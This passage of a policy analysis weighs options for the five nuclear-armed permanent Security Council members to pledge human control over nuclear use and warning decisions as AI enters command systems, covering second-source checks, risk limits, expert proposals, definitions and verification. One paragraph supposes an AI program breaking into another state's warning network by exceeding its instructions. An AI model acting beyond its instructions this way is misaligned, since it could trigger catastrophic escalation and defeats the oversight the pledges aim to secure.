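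A joint pledge could draw on the debate about autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report summarising governments' views, according to which operators should have enough information about the weapon and the situation, use their own judgement, and be able to interrupt or switch off the system. For a warning of attack, this would mean that an officer can see the underlying data, has time to question them, and can refuse to pass the alarm on.

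The five could therefore consider a middle version that adds two promises to the minimal sentence. The first is that a person will check any warning of attack against a source that uses different data and software. This would address the biggest weakness in the worked example. The second is that no nuclear weapon will launch unless a person acts after the decision, which resembles the "positive human actions" that American law already describes as policy.

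These promises would constrain some governments more than others. The United States already tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, usually satellites that detect the launch and radars that later detect the warheads. A country with fewer radars might have no second source for attacks from some directions. Even a country with good coverage gets the radar data late, when it may have only minutes left to launch missiles it expects the attack to destroy. A government that plans to launch on warning might therefore accept the first promise only with an exception for emergencies, which would defeat the promise's purpose.

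A pledge might also require that leaders be told when AI has shaped what they are reading. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The five could agree to this in principle without revealing which programs they use.

A joint pledge would not need to ban AI, which could strengthen human control in some places. Lin's examples concern access to nuclear weapons. Software could flag worrying changes in the records of people who guard or handle them, and a human reviewer would decide what to do. It could also recognise authorised staff by the way they walk.

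The parties to the nuclear ban treaty, none of which has nuclear weapons, would probably see a joint promise covering only the decision to use them as a small step. In December 2026, at a meeting the nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the parties called on those states to ensure human control, specifically mentioning command, control, communication and early-warning systems, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

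### A limit on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan think the discussion of who is in the loop is too narrow. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published in War on the Rocks three weeks after the Lima meeting, they propose a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Each government would estimate this probability for its whole command system, including its AI, and keep it below the limit.

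The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators used to prescribe equipment, such as a certain number of backup systems, without calculating how likely an accident was. From 1975 engineers mapped the chains of failures that could lead to one and estimated the probability of each. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Regulators increasingly let operators decide how to meet such goals. The commission gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the skydiver use either a rip-cord or an automatic device.

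For nuclear command, such a limit would apply equally to old software, new software and tired officers. Governments could also use it to tell when keeping a person in the loop was not enough. A government that faced 30 crisis days a year with the warning system in the worked example would get a false alarm about 0.03 times a year. If the five adopted the reactor figure of one in a million a year, all the later checks together would have to stop all but about 1 in 30,000 of those alarms. The officer who approves 90 per cent of false alarms would fall far short of that standard.

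The objection is that nobody could calculate the real number with any confidence. Reactor engineers can test pumps and valves and know roughly how often they break, but nobody knows how often a president would believe a false alarm during a war, and leaders' behaviour probably matters more than any component. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand while looking precise. Governments would also want to know the risk that the system fails to respond to a real attack, and a limit on accidental launches alone would encourage them to make the system slow.

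Lin offers a looser alternative. He lists conditions that make a particular use of AI less risky:

- mistakes would have small consequences
- civilian firms are already developing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- somebody can check the output against known facts
- the rest of the system works without the AI
- a separate safeguard can limit the damage if it fails

He says these conditions cannot be measured on a common scale, so a planner should count how many hold rather than combine them into one score. Predicting which missile parts need replacing meets most of them, while judging during a crisis whether an enemy intends to attack meets almost none.

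The two approaches could work together. Engineers already estimate failure rates for parts of a command system, and the five could agree that each will do the same for its AI components without publishing the results. Agreeing on a shared number for the whole system is much less realistic. But an advantage of the limit is that a launch on a false alarm would count as a failure even if the president ordered it, provided the governments define "accidental" broadly enough.

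### Proposals from experts of the five countries

Experts from all five countries have discussed these questions in unofficial, or Track 2, meetings. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, held four roundtables in Caen and Geneva between 2022 and 2024. They also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The last roundtable opened in Geneva within a day or so of the official doctrine exchange in Dubai in December 2024.

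The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, a policy brief from the process, proposes that the five start with joint political declarations. They would then accept common principles, including human control, and agree to prohibit offensive AI capabilities, protect data from manipulation and maintain strong cybersecurity. Their technical experts would meet periodically, and their senior leaders at least once every two years. The organisers hoped this would eventually lead to a global agreement.

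The principle of human control in this process is wider than the Lima sentence. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), it includes people's assessment of the output of AI systems. If a system that gives likelihoods rather than fixed answers helps to detect threats, there should be another source to compare it with. This is close to the second-source promise described above.

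The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the organisers' summary of the last roundtable, contains other suggestions. Each of the five would inspect its AI systems regularly and set up reviews of its safeguards against failure. Together they would write guidelines to prevent AI from starting a pre-emptive strike because an algorithm had predicted an attack. The last idea is probably the most practical, because it concerns a specific design that none of the five is known to want.

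The summary has limited authority because the organisers present it as their best effort to capture a discussion with conflicting views, not as a consensus. It includes the opinion that neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, should never be part of any military system. At least four of the five governments clearly won't accept that, and probably none will. Still, people from all five countries attended the discussion, and the organisers reported general support for the statements at Lima and Seoul.

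The other source of expert proposals is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose participants published recommendations in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Trump (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Tianjiao Jiang proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack a nuclear command system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure.

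These proposals would fill a gap in both the minimal and the wider pledge. All the existing promises concern how a state controls its own weapons. If an AI program broke into another country's warning network, perhaps by exceeding its instructions, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether this was the start of an attack. A promise to leave each other's command systems alone might also appeal to China, whose analysts worry more about attacks on Chinese forces than about automation at home. Governments that spy on those systems would find such a promise harder to accept, because an intrusion to gather information can look the same as preparation for sabotage.

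Neither government had publicly endorsed any of this when the Reuters story appeared. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts the value of the existing hotline because Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

### Defining human control

Jiang also proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he argued, Washington and Beijing could use identical words to justify different amounts of automation. They could use the Lima sentence in this way.

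The five would have trouble agreeing on the phrase, because Russia has explicitly rejected it. A definition that dropped the adjective and listed what a person must be able to do might avoid this problem. For example, the five could agree that a person controls a decision only if they can see the evidence, consult someone else and say no. Russia could then call this "decisive human involvement", and the Western states could keep their own terms.

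A more precise definition would be harder to agree on, since it would reveal which governments did not yet meet it. The negotiators might reasonably settle for examples, recording that an automatic launch after a sensor signal does not count as human control and that a launch on the order of an informed leader does. They would leave the cases in between for later. This would at least stop a government from claiming that such an automatic launch meets the pledge.

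### Can anyone check?

Lin argues against agreements in this field because nobody can verify what software a rival is running, and few people reject that argument outright. The Track 2 organisers considered transparency ideal but concluded that the necessary verification measures "do not appear practical in the short term". Saltini and Pan also object that declarations of human control can't be verified, although outsiders couldn't check a numerical limit either.

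Lin's strongest objection is to agreements in which a state gives up something useful. If the United States stopped using AI to find Chinese missile launchers and China secretly continued to look for American submarines, the United States would have lost an advantage. But a state that kept a pledge of human control while a rival cheated would lose very little, because its leader would still decide, and on better evidence. The possible exception is a state so afraid of a surprise strike on its leadership that it wants automatic retaliation, and even that state could rely on a crew in a bunker instead.

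Supporters can also reply that a pledge affects the people who build the systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, including government officials, in Washington that February. The participants knew of no American guidance for judging proposals to put AI into nuclear command, and noted that modernisation of the American system was at an early enough stage to influence its design. A planner writing requirements for a new warning system could cite a presidential promise, particularly one that mentioned a second source. The minimal pledge would help this planner much less.

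The other reply is that a pledge makes a breach easier to expose and criticise. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a fair test, because it has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 told Britain about it, Britain and the United States used his information to press Moscow, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. The treaty made the programme a violation that Moscow had to answer for, but it did not prevent the programme, and exposure took more than fifteen years.

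A breach is also more likely to be exposed in the United States, Britain and France, where a journalist, legislator or disgruntled engineer could reveal it. Such disclosures are less common in Russia and China, and much more dangerous for the person who makes them. A joint pledge would therefore put more pressure on the three Western states, but they would give up little because they have already made the broader promise.

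Physical safeguards would be easier to check than software, because inspectors can see that a launch control room has two chairs and two key switches but cannot see what a program would do in a crisis. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, from a Russian news site that is not always reliable, lists several such safeguards, including mechanical locks that need two people and one-way data links, which let information into a command centre but not out. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years, so there is some precedent for these inspections. A visit would not rule out a hidden automatic link, but it would make one more expensive and riskier to maintain.

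Checks like these are far off, but the five governments do not need to wait for them before adopting a pledge. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues more broadly that a political principle has to be turned into operational safeguards. A government can introduce such safeguards by itself and later show some of them to the others.

### Five ways to adopt a pledge

The five could adopt a pledge through a leaders' statement, their national reports, parallel declarations, the glossary or a technical working group. They could start with the easiest option, a common heading in their national reports, while diplomats negotiate a sentence for a leaders' statement. A leaders' statement would have the most authority, but it depends on relations among the five leaders, which officials cannot control.

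The five leaders could issue a single sentence, as they did in their statement of January 2022. The obvious text is the Lima sentence without any reference to AI. A better text is unlikely at this level because all five leaders would have to approve every added clause. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised at Shenzhen could produce the first draft. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three might begin with modest steps such as telling each other about missile launches. A pledge of human control would be at least as modest, and because it wouldn't limit the number of weapons, it would avoid China's usual objection that its arsenal is too small for such talks.

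But Britain and France have been reluctant to join nuclear talks outside the P5 process, mainly because their arsenals are small. They would probably prefer a sentence drafted in the P5 process and issued by all five leaders together to one that three leaders wrote first. France chairs the process until about September 2027 and could circulate such a draft without calling a summit. If one government refused, its objection would at least become known, though perhaps only to the officials in the room.

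The five states' common reporting framework could include a heading for control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. France's latest national report already has this heading, and the framework came about under French leadership more than a decade ago, so France is well placed to propose the addition. Each government would write its own text under the heading, without needing the others' approval.

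The five would get more from their reports if each agreed to answer the same few questions: who decides to use nuclear weapons, who checks a warning and against what, what a person must do before a weapon launches, and whether these answers also apply to automation without AI. Russia and China could easily answer the first, and it would be informative if a state left the second blank. However, separate answers would not amount to a joint pledge, and the reports might not be due again until the preparatory meetings for the next review conference, which normally start about two years after the previous conference.

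The precedent usually mentioned for a joint pledge is Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China and declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992. On 17 September 2012, at the UN in New York, the five and Mongolia adopted what King's College London's collection calls "parallel declarations" on that status, and the five promised in theirs to respect it. Neither declaration was a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify either.

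In the parallel arrangement with Mongolia, the five all signed one text and Mongolia signed another. This avoided a treaty but still required the five to agree on wording. For human control, the same arrangement might be most useful for including states without nuclear weapons. The five would issue their pledge, and a group of other states would issue its own declaration welcoming the pledge and repeating that any use of nuclear weapons is unacceptable. That would answer the complaint that those states were being asked to approve of nuclear use by humans.

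The declarations of April 1995 are a better model for five separate texts. Each of the five states declared that it would not use nuclear weapons against states without them. Four of the declarations had similar wording and exceptions, while China's had no exceptions. A few days later the Security Council passed resolution 984, which took note of all five. A similar resolution could take note of the five existing promises of human control. Su and colleagues suggest a declaration endorsed by the Council to reinforce national ones. Since each of the five can veto a Council resolution, adopting one would show that none objected to the others' wording.

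This would be the quickest way to get something resembling a joint position, since the national texts already exist. But it would preserve all the differences between them, and a government might use the resolution as a reason to do nothing more. States outside the five might also ask for stronger language in the Council. According to Pravda.Ru, the nuclear-armed states all withheld support from General Assembly resolution 80/23, which called for human control of nuclear command, because they found its language vague enough to restrict their armed forces.

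The Track 2 organisers recommended adding an entry on AI and nuclear command to the five states' glossary, partly because debating definitions is an easy way to start talks. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report also recommends agreeing on shared terminology before trying anything more ambitious. The two recommendations are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported both projects.

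A glossary would help because even specialists seem to define AI differently. The workshop participants said that AI was already part of American early warning and signals processing. Three months after that report, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its command systems. They may disagree about the facts, but more probably they disagree about what AI is, since the workshop counted older rule-based programs. Two governments could misunderstand each other in the same way, and one could conclude that the other was lying.

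The working group took about four years to produce the first edition of the glossary, and an entry on human control would probably be among the hardest to write. Defining human control would also not commit a state to keeping it. The five would do better to begin with "artificial intelligence", "automation" and "human in the loop", which they need to discuss the subject at all. Translating these terms would bring up the problem that the Russian word for control can also mean monitoring.

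**A working group with technologists** would partly revive the original British idea of a meeting between nuclear laboratories. Since then, the five countries' experts on the treaty banning nuclear tests have worked together on methods for inspecting suspected test sites, and all five sent equipment and staff to a large practice inspection in Jordan in 2014. In 2016 the five listed this group of experts among the main achievements of the P5 process.

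For human control, the group could include officers who have worked in warning centres and engineers who build and test AI systems. Shanahan wants experts from technology companies and universities to help with American studies of the problem, and the five could involve such experts too. The group could begin with old false alarms, such as those of 1979 and 1983, and ask how a modern program would have handled the data and what an officer would have needed to overrule it. It would not need to discuss any country's current system.

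It could then compare how each state reviews its own safeguards. The United States has carried out such a review, and Su and colleagues think future ones should include failures of AI models. The five could exchange the questions they ask in these reviews and keep the answers secret. The Geneva organisers suggested giving the subject to the P5 process's recently created experts' track, which would avoid an argument about creating a new body. The three Western states would still have to accept routine technical work with Russia during the war. All five would also have to send people with enough knowledge to be useful, and their security services are most reluctant to send those people.
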